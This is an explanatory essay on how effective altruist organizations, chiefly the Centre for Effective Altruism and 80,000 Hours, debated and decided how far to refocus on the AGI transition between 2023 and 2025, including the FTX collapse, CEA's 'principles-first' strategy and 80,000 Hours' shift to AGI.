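# How effective altruist organizations turned toward the AGI transition, 2023 to 2025

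## Effective altruism and its organizations before the shift

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then act on the answer. Scholars at Oxford first formalized the idea, and according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. Between 2023 and 2025 the movement's main organizations had to decide how far to reorganize around the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, made AGI its focus in 2025, while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, declined to become an AI organization. William MacAskill, a philosopher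 who helped found both organizations, also set up the research group Forethought in Oxford. He and Forethought urged the movement to work on a wider range of AGI problems.

Part of the difficulty was that EA can be seen as both a philosophy and a movement. *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (Berkey 2020) quotes a definition favoured by the philosopher Peter Singer, which calls EA "a philosophy and social movement". Berkey observes that people who see it as both have to ask which beliefs a person must share to count as an effective altruist, partly in light of what they are trying to build. Focusing on a single problem is harder for EA as a movement than as a philosophy, since many of its members joined because of malaria or factory farming.

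### Choosing a cause

EA organizations use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that people can choose to work on. The usual ones are global health and poverty, factory farming, and catastrophes that could threaten humanity, especially pandemics and advanced AI. GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life. *Effective altruism in depth* compares the $97 million that goes to advocacy against factory farming with the roughly $5 billion that American pet shelters receive each year.

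To compare problems as unlike as these, effective altruists apply three tests: scale, neglectedness and tractability. For scale, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* tells readers to ask how many people a problem affects, how severely and for how long. Neglectedness depends on how many people and resources are already at work on it, and tractability on how much of it extra effort would solve. The tests fit together as a multiplication:

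good done per extra dollar = scale (good done per percent of the problem solved) × tractability (percent solved per percent of extra resources) × neglectedness (percent of extra resources per extra dollar)

Effective altruists give so much weight to how neglected a problem is because an extra million dollars enlarges a $10 million field by 10% but a $10 billion field by only 0.01%.

The movement's introduction illustrates the method with pandemics and terrorism. Terrorists have killed around 500,000 people in the last 50 years, and COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million. Yet the United States spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and has spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the last decade. By these figures, pandemics are both the larger and the more neglected problem. The comparison doesn't show how tractable either problem is, and some of the counterterrorism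 spending may be why terrorism's death toll is low. The next step is therefore to look for work that more money would improve, such as policy research on pandemic response.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, drastically changes the scale test. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one generation per century. A million generations would then be still to come, and a problem that affects all of them would be far larger than one that affects only people alive today. The main practical objection is that nobody can be sure of helping people so far in the future, so it is better to work where one can be confident of doing some good.

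An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if everybody who might have lived afterwards counts too. Todd uses the same reasoning to rank climate change below engineered pandemics, since he finds nothing in the UN climate panel's projections that would end civilization.

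AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent AI catastrophes, chiefly those caused by systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Its technical core is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Todd argues that this is difficult because engineers cannot write a goal directly into a modern system. They instead adjust its trillions of numerical parameters according to whether its behaviour looks right, and they cannot tell from good behaviour in the cases they checked what it will do in others.

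### The organizations

80,000 Hours takes its name from the length of a working life. It began in 2011, when its founders could find no good advice on questions such as whether to work at a non-profit or earn money and give it away. It now publishes career guides and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. In 2016 it was small but reached many people. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported costs of £250,000 for the year, 834,000 visitors to its site in eleven months, and 88,000 newsletter subscribers, more than all other EA organizations had combined. About 43% of the career changes it recorded came from people who wanted to get more involved in the EA community. Many newcomers therefore learned early on what the movement cared about from its list of problems.

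The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports people who have already joined the effective altruism community. Zach Robinson (2024), writing as its new chief executive, described its main programs. CEA runs the EA Global conferences, supports smaller ones that local members organize, and funds and advises hundreds of local and university groups. It also moderates the EA Forum, the website where organizations announce their decisions and members dispute them. Its community health team deals with interpersonal problems, and its communications team works with the press.

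The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It makes grants for global health, farm animal welfare, AI safety and pandemic prevention, and it supplied most of CEA's budget. EA Funds serves smaller donors, who give to a fund for a particular cause and let specialist grantmakers choose the recipients. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income.

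Until the mid-2020s, CEA, 80,000 Hours, EA Funds and Giving What We Can were projects of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, rather than separate legal entities. This made it easy to start new projects, but it also exposed all of them to any legal claim against Effective Ventures.

### AI before ChatGPT

These organizations were paying attention to AI before 2023. In 2015, 80,000 Hours listed technical AI safety researchers among the community's most pressing shortages, and a year later it ranked risks from AI first on its list of problems. It had scored the ten most promising areas on scale, neglectedness and tractability, with every two points representing a factor of ten. Health in the developing world came last, and *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes AI as "over a thousand times more promising", a gap of more than six points. That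 figure held only under 80,000 Hours' baseline assumptions, and readers could take a quiz to see how the ranking changed under their own.

Todd says he and his colleagues arrived at that ranking by repeatedly asking whether there was a larger and more neglected problem. They started with health in poor countries, then moved to factory farming, and then to future generations and existential risk. In 2016 a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. The founders concluded that AI was the most likely cause of the next transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

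Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reached a similar view in the same year. Its *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* raises a "serious possibility" that AI could bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The staff had no confidence about how the future would play out, but they saw making AI a priority as "a risk worth taking" and planned a formal review in about a year.

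For most of a decade, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first among problems but did not work mostly on it, and the ranking caused little tension with support for a broad range of causes. Of the 32 career changes from 2015 and 2016 that 80,000 Hours rated most valuable, 16 led to jobs at EA organizations and only four to AI safety or graduate study in machine learning. In 2025, 80,000 Hours acknowledged "varying amounts of investment" in AI over the years and between its programs.

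80,000 Hours explains on its current problem list how much the ranking depends on philosophy. Its controversial premises are that AGI may come soon and transform the world, that existential risks and future generations deserve heavy weight, and that very uncertain work is worth doing. For a reader who rejects all of them, AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health move up. A reader who also sets animals aside might put global health first. But someone who cares only about people alive today, and who still expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030, would plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top. If AGI is close, the case for working on it no longer depends on longtermism, so a change in forecasts can persuade people who were unmoved by years of moral argument.

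### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. The FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By September 2022 it had awarded $160 million, including substantial sums to groups that promoted effective altruism. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November after misusing its customers' funds. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison term for the fraud, as Fortune (2024) reported.

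FTX's funding stopped, and recipients had to return some of what it had already given. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* in late 2023 that its two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures reviewed tens of thousands of messages and found no evidence that anyone in the organization had known of the fraud. Britain's charity regulator conducted its own inquiry and also found no wrongdoing. Neither finding settled a separate complaint that leaders of the movement had been warned about Bankman-Fried's conduct and had done too little.

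In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024), the text of a conference talk, Robinson gave what he called an extremely rough measure of the damage to EA's reputation. Over 70% of press stories about EA were positive in the three months before the collapse, and over 70% were negative in the three months after. Much of the public had not heard of effective altruism at all. Robinson cited one estimate that around 20% of Americans had, and a more conservative one of under 3%.

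In December 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 community members about the FTX crisis for its *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Average satisfaction with the community had dropped by only about half a point on a ten-point scale, but 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organizations, 31% had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Only 25% reported concerns about EA's principles. The survey could not reach people who had already left, so it may understate the disillusionment. In 2024, Rethink Priorities reported in *Updates on community health survey results* that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower still, and that 41% of respondents agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership.

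Behaviour changed more than opinion did. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. The EA newsletter went from gaining around 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. Smaller outreach budgets may explain some of this, since the movement lost funding and reputation in the same month and nobody has separated the effects of the two. 80,000 Hours had no comparable fall, perhaps because many of its readers came for career advice and had little attachment to effective altruism.

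Effective Ventures decided to break itself up. Over one to two years, CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become independent organizations with their own leaders and boards. Effective Ventures wanted the group to be more resilient and expected each organization to be better able to pursue its own goals, which soon diverged.

### A field with its own institutions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after the FTX bankruptcy, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. AI timelines, or estimates of when AGI or similarly capable AI will arrive, had already been getting shorter. By Todd's account, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five. In the fall of 2023, thousands of professional researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047,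 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But they gave the full automation of all occupations a 50% chance only by 2116. The answers to these similar-sounding questions were almost 70 years apart, which is a reason to distrust any single date, though both forecasts had moved earlier.

Concern about AI catastrophe also became respectable. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies. That year Britain and the United States set up government institutes for AI safety, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. New non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research tested models for dangerous capabilities.

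In 2022 roughly 400 people worked full time at organizations devoted to AI safety, about 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 the total was around 1,100, and the policy side had grown fastest, from about 100 people to 500. These rough counts leave out many academics. An older version of the movement's own introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, put the number of alignment researchers at "a couple of hundred", compared with tens of thousands of people making AI more powerful. The current version gives a few thousand, perhaps a tenfold increase, but they are as badly outnumbered as before, because it puts the number of people making AI more powerful at hundreds of thousands or possibly millions.

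The growth was a success for EA, but also an awkward one. A graduate who worried about AI in 2016 would probably have found like-minded people through the movement. By 2024, such a graduate could join a government institute or a testing lab without having heard of EA. Those who did know of it might have had reasons to keep their distance, since Politico had run several articles on its influence over AI policy.

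Organizations that had ranked AI first for years, and now thought AGI might be only a few years away, had to decide whether to drop their other causes and specialize, which would mean less help for people who relied on them for work on animal welfare or global health. They also had to decide whether to keep calling themselves effective altruist organizations, since FTX's collapse was recent and AI safety could recruit on its own. Those that did turn to AGI had to decide which of its problems to include. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while for many of the other risks "the number is in the tens".

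## The Centre for Effective Altruism's refusal to adopt a single cause

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a chance to change direction in 2023, when it had no permanent leader. Max Dalton had stepped down as executive director, and in April Ben West took over until CEA could find a successor. West wrote in CEA's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023) that the forecast on CEA's internal prediction market was for the search to take between six months and a year.

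### The 2023 search for a chief executive

The boards of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charities, asked Dalton, Michelle Hutchinson and Claire Zabel to run the search. In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel (2023) said they would welcome candidates who wanted to shut down programs, replace many of the staff, rename the organization or build something closer to a mass movement. A candidate could also propose that CEA concentrate on specific causes. They thought organizations did better when a leader with a strong vision was free to pursue it. They rated much of CEA's past work highly but suspected that some alternatives, such as building communities around single causes, could do even more good.

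Some members of the movement responded by proposing their own directions for CEA. Leong (2023), in *CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI*, wanted it to help people work out how to do the most good while AI was advancing rapidly. He had in mind a much broader discussion than AI safety, including, for example, whether to spend on malaria nets now or on long-term economic growth. Others doubted that a new leader could change much. The pseudonymous grumpy squid, in *grumpy squid's quick takes*, wrote that trustees, funders and past decisions would constrain whoever was hired, and noted that one of the three people running the search led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for the EA community.

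By the end of August the committee had received over 400 nominations, approached more than 150 people and received over 25 applications. According to Dalton (2023), in *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*, around 20 applicants wrote a strategic vision for CEA. Some proposed fairly radical departures, and about half stayed close to what CEA was already doing. The committee gave more weight to how well a candidate had reasoned than to whether it agreed with the plan. Some of the top candidates wanted big changes. Dalton withheld the details to protect their privacy and keep the committee's options open, so it is unclear how many, if any, wanted to turn CEA into an AI organization.

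The boards chose Zach Robinson, who was then running Effective Ventures in the United States, and the Centre for Effective Altruism announced the choice on December 28 in *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023). One commenter complained that such a long search had ended with the obvious insider, and a member of the committee conceded that Robinson had been among its five to ten most promising people from the start. Another commenter liked the choice but worried about Robinson's ties to Open Philanthropy, where he used to work, and to the AI company Anthropic, since he sat on the trust that helps oversee it.

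In CEA's strategy of March 2025, Zach Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, wrote that CEA would not wind down, break itself up, change its name or become "an AI org".

### Robinson's case for principles

Robinson started in February 2024 and explained his choice that August in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024). He committed CEA to promoting the movement's way of choosing problems rather than any one answer to which problem matters most. He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means giving weight to numbers, so that saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten. A scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's own ideas. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, whether or not they are nearby or similar to the helper. In practice, this often means helping animals, future generations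 and people in poor countries. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that limited time and money force people to set priorities.

Of Robinson's three main arguments, the one about adaptability bears most directly on AGI. He argued that people who know how to choose a problem can choose again when the facts change, and he credited this habit with the movement's early attention to farmed animals, pandemics and AI safety itself. He thought a community devoted purely to making AI safe would be much worse at handling whatever came next, such as governing the world after AGI or deciding how to treat digital minds that might be sentient. Even someone who expects AI to dominate the coming decades therefore has a reason to preserve this general method. But the argument is weaker if AGI will arrive soon. If it is three years away rather than thirty, the ability to change course later is less valuable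 and expertise in AI is more valuable.

Robinson's second argument was that outreach for single causes might never reach people who ask how to do more good with their careers or donations before they care about any particular problem. He offered himself as an example. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, which he regarded as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". A job at Open Philanthropy, where he could work on several causes, drew him in. He changed his mind about AI after many hours of talking with colleagues who shared his values, and who were often vegans giving 10% of their income to the global poor. This is only one case, and Robinson acknowledged that the philosophy puts other people off while a particular cause excites them.

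The third argument is that people working on different causes learn from one another. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on persuading companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily, and Robinson doubted that the two groups would have met without EA. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining the movement, though the figure doesn't show how many changed because of an argument and how many because their new friends favored another cause.

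Robinson acknowledged several arguments for the other side. The community might have unfixable faults, including echo chambers, conflicts of interest and a lack of diversity. Because its causes share one name, a scandal in AI safety can hurt animal campaigners who had nothing to do with it. Some people take the idea of maximizing good to dangerous or unhealthy extremes. And if one cause is much more important than the others, an organization that concentrates on it can build expertise and relationships that a general one will not.

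Robinson argued that the movement should have both principles-first work and specialization, as an investor holds a portfolio, with organizations such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy taking different approaches. He did not try to show that the principles-first approach is better. His modest claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain why CEA in particular should be the generalist. He addressed that in a footnote, noting that promoting the principles had long been CEA's mission and that CEA already had the staff and programs for it. Those are good reasons to avoid the disruption of a change, but they would persuade few people who thought CEA had chosen the wrong mission.

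### How CEA treated causes in practice

CEA could not avoid choosing between causes altogether, because a conference has a limited number of sessions and a course a limited number of weeks. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, 33% of the content on the three main stages dealt with matters that cut across causes, such as how to set priorities or build skills. Robinson divided the rest into existential risk (64%), global health and development (21%) and animal welfare (15%). Multiplying each figure by the remaining 67% gives the shares of the whole:

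| Subject | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all main-stage content |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause | – | 33% |
| Existential risk | 64% | about 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | about 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | about 10% |

Existential risk took up more of the main stages than general material did, and nearly twice as much as global health and animal welfare combined. These figures exclude workshops and meetups, which were more general.

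In 2024 CEA went further and devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. Robinson attributed the choice to the priorities of CEA's funder, an interest in trying single-cause events, and the kind of people who usually attended in the Bay Area. He called the event a notable exception to CEA's practice of admitting people from a range of causes. In September 2024 a member of the events team said CEA had no current plans to repeat the experiment, and the 2025 Bay Area conference had no such theme.

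The introductory course has a similar but less obvious tilt. In the first three weeks, students read about differences in impact, with examples from global health, and about extending empathy to animals. The next three weeks cover the "most important century" thesis (that developments in this century, above all in AI, could shape the whole future), then longtermism, then risks from AI. The course ends with less common causes, the importance of thinking for oneself, and putting the ideas into practice. A student could see this order as a fair history of how many effective altruists changed their minds, while a critic could see it as an argument that leads to AI.

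Robinson acknowledged that AI safety received more attention than any other cause and expected this to continue, in line with the views of CEA's staff, its main funder and the experts it consulted, though he sometimes worried that it could go too far. He said that "principles-first" did not mean "principles only". The approach mainly affected who could take part. CEA did not approve or reject Forum posts based on their cause, and someone with an unusual cause could get into a conference by making a good case for it. MacAskill later worried that the phrase "principles-first" can protect the movement's old causes from competition with new ones.

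### Did the principles predict anything?

The most popular critical comment on Robinson's post came from a member who writes as Arepo. Arepo objected that CEA had stated the same principles for years and that those principles gave almost no idea of what it would do next. Arepo asked what an organization would do differently because it recognized tradeoffs. To Arepo, scope sensitivity seemed to be part of impartiality, and careful thinking seemed necessary for any attempt to do good. Arepo also wanted transparency on the list, since the movement had grown up around groups such as GiveWell that demand it of charities.

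Chris Leong, who had proposed the broader AI discussion during the search, defended the post. He thought the movement had lacked direction since Dalton's departure, so a clear statement was an improvement in itself. He also thought people could find the detail in many other places.

Robinson replied with cases in which an organization follows one principle but not another. He thought the Gates Foundation's work on American schools was probably scope-sensitive, since it uses data to help as many pupils as it can, but not impartial, since pupils in Nigeria might need the money more. Animal sanctuaries care about many species but help far fewer animals per dollar than campaigns aimed at companies. He considered transparency a means that organizations could reasonably use to different degrees. A charity evaluator needs a lot of it, while a group working on dangerous biology may need to keep secrets.

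These examples show that the principles are not empty or redundant, since they exclude a lot of ordinary philanthropy, but they don't show that the principles help people predict what CEA will do. A conference that gave 20% of its main stages to existential risk would fit the four principles as well as one that gave it 43%, and Arepo complained in a further reply that members still did not know how CEA weighed longtermist causes against others. CEA's narrower rules, such as the one on Forum posts, did let people predict its behaviour.

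A commenter called Jason suggested more rules of that kind. He argued that CEA's funding could skew its choice of staff and experts as well as its programs, so CEA should publish guardrails to protect the general approach. One was that nobody should judge community builders by which causes their members choose. He thought it was fine for a funder to recruit people for work on existential risk, but it should say so and not present the result as general EA.

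### Team or customers

Some people had proposed that CEA should match its priorities to those of the community, as measured by surveys. Robinson's post rejected this, partly because respondents had not all thought equally hard about the question, and partly because CEA did not exist to satisfy its members. His sentence "I view the community as CEA’s team, not its customers" caused more argument than the principles did.

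Arepo thought this could become a way to avoid answering criticism. The commenter AGB pointed out that four of CEA's five programs serve members by giving them conferences, advice and a forum that are free, cheap or hard to find elsewhere. Even if CEA serves members to benefit the wider world, they are like the customers of a business that serves people to make a profit. AGB also compared members to the parishioners of a church, and said that if CEA would not serve them it should change its name. Ben West, who had left CEA by then, replied that it was the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists.

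Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and helped to found EA Global, argued instead that CEA can lead because people see it as representing the community and have trusted it to solve coordination problems. In his view, they gave it that power on the condition that it act on their behalf. Jason agreed about some programs, such as university groups, because a university has room for only one healthy EA group and whoever runs it uses up a shared resource. But anyone can start another conference, so he thought CEA was freer to choose the speakers and causes at its own, provided it did not interfere with events that other people arranged around them. Habryka disagreed about conferences too, because CEA had relied heavily on its role as coordinator when it created EA Global.

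Sarah Cheng, who worked on the EA Forum, gave an example of how doing good can differ from serving existing users. When her team redesigned the site in 2023, most of the community's feedback was negative, but the new users she interviewed overwhelmingly liked the design. If the team had asked regular users to vote, it might have kept the old one.

After more than two weeks of this, Robinson suggested putting the analogy aside. He agreed that most of CEA's impact came through the community and that CEA ought to communicate more. But he said it would keep judging a conference mainly by how many people it moved to better careers, not by how much they enjoyed it, which was why it had felt able to cut meals and snacks. He added that if CEA had customers, they were the donors. Jason replied that talk of snacks made the critics sound selfish. As he understood them, they wanted a say in what would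 do the most good. Robinson conceded only a little on that point, saying when asked directly that the community's views, weighted by how much people had thought about causes, should be "one data point among many".

### Stewardship

Before its strategy of March 2025, CEA had mostly provided infrastructure and support. In the strategy, Robinson and Howie proposed "stewardship", by which they meant taking more responsibility for the community's direction, for shared goods such as its reputation, and for coordination between organizations. They distinguished this from ownership, since others were welcome to lead and CEA could not make decisions that everyone had to follow. A later dispute illustrated the distinction. After the funding platform Manifund made a hiring decision that he objected to, Robinson wrote as head of CEA that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could hire whom it liked, but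 that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform at CEA events.

CEA had spent 2024 preparing. It hired more than 20 people, cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, mostly by running cheaper events, and deliberately put off trying to enlarge the community. For 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie set four goals: to grow the community, improve the EA brand, find more sources of funding for the movement, and strengthen CEA itself. They expected growth to bring in more people who would give money or change careers, and to prove to funders, members and outsiders that EA had recovered from the collapse of FTX.

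The emphasis on growth surprised Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. In a comment on the strategy, he argued that if FTX had damaged morale and trust, CEA should put much of its effort into better governance and a fuller account of what had gone wrong. He added that new members with little background might make older ones feel the movement was drifting away from them. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work on growth, replied that growth was one of four goals, that it included keeping existing members, and that CEA wanted a moderate rate it could sustain. Nanda largely agreed once another staff member described the aim as "sustainable momentum". Leong saw a tension that rewording could not remove, because people who care about the principles themselves are rarer than people who care about one of the causes, and a movement that grows quickly has less time to teach its newcomers.

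In their progress report, Robinson and Howie (2026) say the number of people using CEA's programs grew by 20–25% at every level of involvement in the first year, against targets of 7.5–10%. It had declined moderately in each of the two previous years. Core staff rose from 42 to 66, although 13 of the 38 new hires transferred from Effective Ventures or EA Funds, which merged with CEA in July 2025. Spending rose by only 0.4%, excluding the merger and an Oxford office that CEA took over.

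CEA made much less progress on the brand. It planned to expand its communications team from one person to seven but ended the year with three, after hiring five and losing three. Some candidates were nervous about EA's reputation. Surveys by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 found that people who had heard of EA mostly felt positively about it, about the same as the year before, and Robinson and Howie did not claim much credit for this. CEA also remained part of Effective Ventures two years after *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* announced its plan to leave. It now hoped to leave in the first half of 2026.

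### What the growth figures can show

CEA sorted people into levels by what they did in a year. The lowest level, people exploring the ideas, grew from about 47,000 to 58,000. Most of them had viewed at least three pages of the movement's website. The next level, which included people who finished an online course or went to a regional conference, grew from about 8,000 to 10,000. The third, mainly people at EA Global, grew from about 3,900 to 4,900. CEA also estimated that the number of recent participants in jobs it considered high-impact had risen by about 20%, to about 2,700, but it lost access to the data for this estimate in November and had to extrapolate.

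These large increases are good evidence against the worry that, after FTX, a broad EA could no longer attract people at any reasonable cost. They are weaker evidence that the strategy caused the recovery. CEA had not tried to grow in 2024, so almost any effort would have looked good by comparison, and some of the increase came from adding events, such as expanding from three small EA Summits to nine. Public interest in AI was also rising, and nobody knows how many newcomers would have come anyway.

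The figures don't show whether CEA should be a principles-first organization or an AI organization. CEA counted people in its own programs and did not report which causes had attracted them or which they went on to choose. If most of the new people came because of AI, the growth would support specializing in AI as much as it would support a principles-first approach. Attendance also doesn't measure whether people apply the four principles. The EA Forum, where members argue about priorities in public, hardly grew. The number of people who logged in rose by 1%, and the number of more active users was flat.

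### The 2026 criticism from a former employee

In May 2026 a former CEA staff member argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) that growth was part of the problem. hbesceli agreed that EA needs a steward and that the steward should put principles first, but thought the steward should be judged by whether people in the movement live by those principles. hbesceli feared that EA was "dying" by that standard, whatever its attendance figures, and thought that questions that had once been open now came with expected answers.

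The essay's best evidence comes from hbesceli's own work managing CEA's grants to local community builders from 2018 to 2021. hbesceli decided whether to renew grants largely by looking at case studies of members who had gone on to jobs with a potentially large impact. An organizer whose salary depended on such cases had an incentive to steer people toward careers that CEA would recognize, even while giving them supposedly open-minded advice. hbesceli compared this to a university careers counselor who would lose the job unless students entered particular professions. Jason wanted a guardrail against the same danger in 2024. hbesceli could not say how much harm the incentive had done and did not know how common the practice still was, but Robinson had written that CEA emphasized career changes more than any other measure in its decisions.

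hbesceli saw a second mechanism in who stays. It is easier to engage people who already share the movement's conclusions than people who accept its principles and doubt the rest, so a push for engagement speeds up a sorting that happens in any community. Experienced members also have little reason to come back once they have found the job that the recruiters had in mind. The other evidence for decline is thinner. It includes a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology, and the author's impression that few longstanding members belong to a local group or post on the Forum.

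On FTX, hbesceli argued, as Nanda had a year earlier, that people had lost trust in EA partly for good reason, because leaders of the movement had celebrated Bankman-Fried. In this view, no communications team could restore that trust by improving the brand. CEA had asked for messaging that was both honest and positive, and hbesceli wondered what would happen to true statements about EA that were not positive.

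CEA had anticipated some of this. Robinson and Howie reported that they had held back programs they judged unready, even though expanding them would have raised the numbers, and that they had run the biggest EA Global ever without lowering the bar for admission. Those precautions protect the quality of the programs but do less about the incentive that hbesceli described, since an excellent program can still lead everyone to the same conclusions. But hbesceli's remedy is hard to apply, because it is much harder to measure whether a community seeks the truth than to count its members, and a steward who relied on impressions could go wrong for years without noticing.

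Some of CEA's own staff agreed with parts of the criticism. Sarah Cheng, who had run CEA's online team, wrote *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) after she left for 80,000 Hours. She was proud that her team had met all its growth goals for 2025, and she thought that more people working on EA causes could do a lot of good. But she thought that growth, which helps people act on the movement's answers, made sense only if the search for those answers was healthy, and she was not convinced that it was. Over the year, CEA had cut staff time on the Forum from about five full-time positions to two, and she estimated a little over one and a half for 2026. She would have preferred a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet.

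CEA's plans for 2026 focused somewhat less on immediate growth. Robinson and Howie set a growth target of 10–15%, deliberately lower than what CEA had achieved in 2025, so that staff could prepare for much faster expansion from 2027. Cheng reported that her team had mostly stopped pursuing growth. From conversations with colleagues, she expected the strategy beginning in 2027 to give some attention to how the movement works out what does the most good. She meant that CEA would make sure somebody kept doing this research, not that it would do the research itself. Nothing in her account suggested that CEA was reconsidering its refusal to become an AI organization.

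## 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AGI

On March 20, 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the AGI transition, the period in which AGI arrives and reshapes society (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Its existing articles and podcast episodes on other problems would stay online. CEA, by contrast, published its refusal to become an AI organization about a week later.

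Niel Bowerman had been chief executive since January 2024. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said that interim leadership after the collapse of FTX had made ambitious plans difficult, and that his appointment made the organization stable enough to develop a focus. Chana Messinger, who had just moved from CEA to run the new video program, wrote that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year.

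### The argument

Bowerman and his colleagues thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the team would have guessed five years earlier. They cited Metaculus forecasts, Epoch AI's research on what might limit the growth of AI systems, the opinions of people inside the leading AI companies, and a Convergence Analysis review of the arguments, written by someone who was about to join 80,000 Hours. They also thought the laws and norms for AGI were still unsettled, so people who acted soon could influence them. They thought few people were doing this work and 80,000 Hours could send more.

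80,000 Hours described its goal as cause-impartial, meaning that it would work on whatever problem does the most good, even if that left only one. Larks, a Forum member who supported the change, argued that being neutral between causes had never meant supporting all of them, and pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach cleanups.

The forecast that AGI could arrive soon explains why 80,000 Hours narrowed its work in 2025 better than its ranking of AI does, since it had ranked AI first since 2016. A reader who starts with global health and comes across the argument for AI a few years later still has most of a career left if AGI is decades away, but many such readers will be too late if it is five years away. Arden Koehler, who led the website team, added that the site claimed to give people the key information for a high-impact career but did not reflect the possibility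 of short timelines, or the variety of risks that AI poses besides misalignment. Her team was small, and she thought its new work had to go into fixing these gaps.

Even if this argument shows that AI is the best problem for more people to work on, it doesn't show that an organization known for AI will send more people into the field than one known for general career advice, which might attract a larger audience and persuade part of it to work on AI. Bowerman and his colleagues acknowledged that they were "taking a bet", and Messinger conceded that the announcement alone did not fully make the case.

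### What changed and what stayed

Staff would choose projects by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work related to AI. A guide to selling AI software would probably fail this test, while an article about pandemics could pass because AI may make biological weapons easier to design. Some cases needed judgment, such as an update on mirror life (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize).

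The test excludes a lot of valuable work. One commenter, Maxtandy, suggested that progress in the usual causes might improve the transition, for example if AI systems came to copy human values. Cody Fenwick, of 80,000 Hours, doubted it. He wrote that even if the world halved malaria deaths in a year, AGI would not be meaningfully more likely to be aligned, and that the reason to prevent those deaths is that the people's lives matter. Another commenter asked about animals, which will greatly outnumber the humans AGI affects. Jess Binksmith replied that 80,000 Hours included nonhuman sentient beings in its definition of impact and would continue to do so.

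The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought the test assumed too much, because he saw no credible way for AGI to go well. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop its development, and he accused it of having done harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies. Koehler replied that research on how to pause AGI fell within the new focus. She was less pessimistic than Miller about surviving AGI, but doubted more than he did that anyone could persuade the whole world to give up such a lucrative technology.

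On April 4, after questions from CEA and others, Bowerman posted a tentative plan for each program:

| Program | Before the change | Plan in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Many problems, with AI ranked first | No new articles unrelated to AGI; old ones stay up but get less promotion |
| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% on AI |
| Video | New, with no settled strategy | Mostly topics relevant to AGI |
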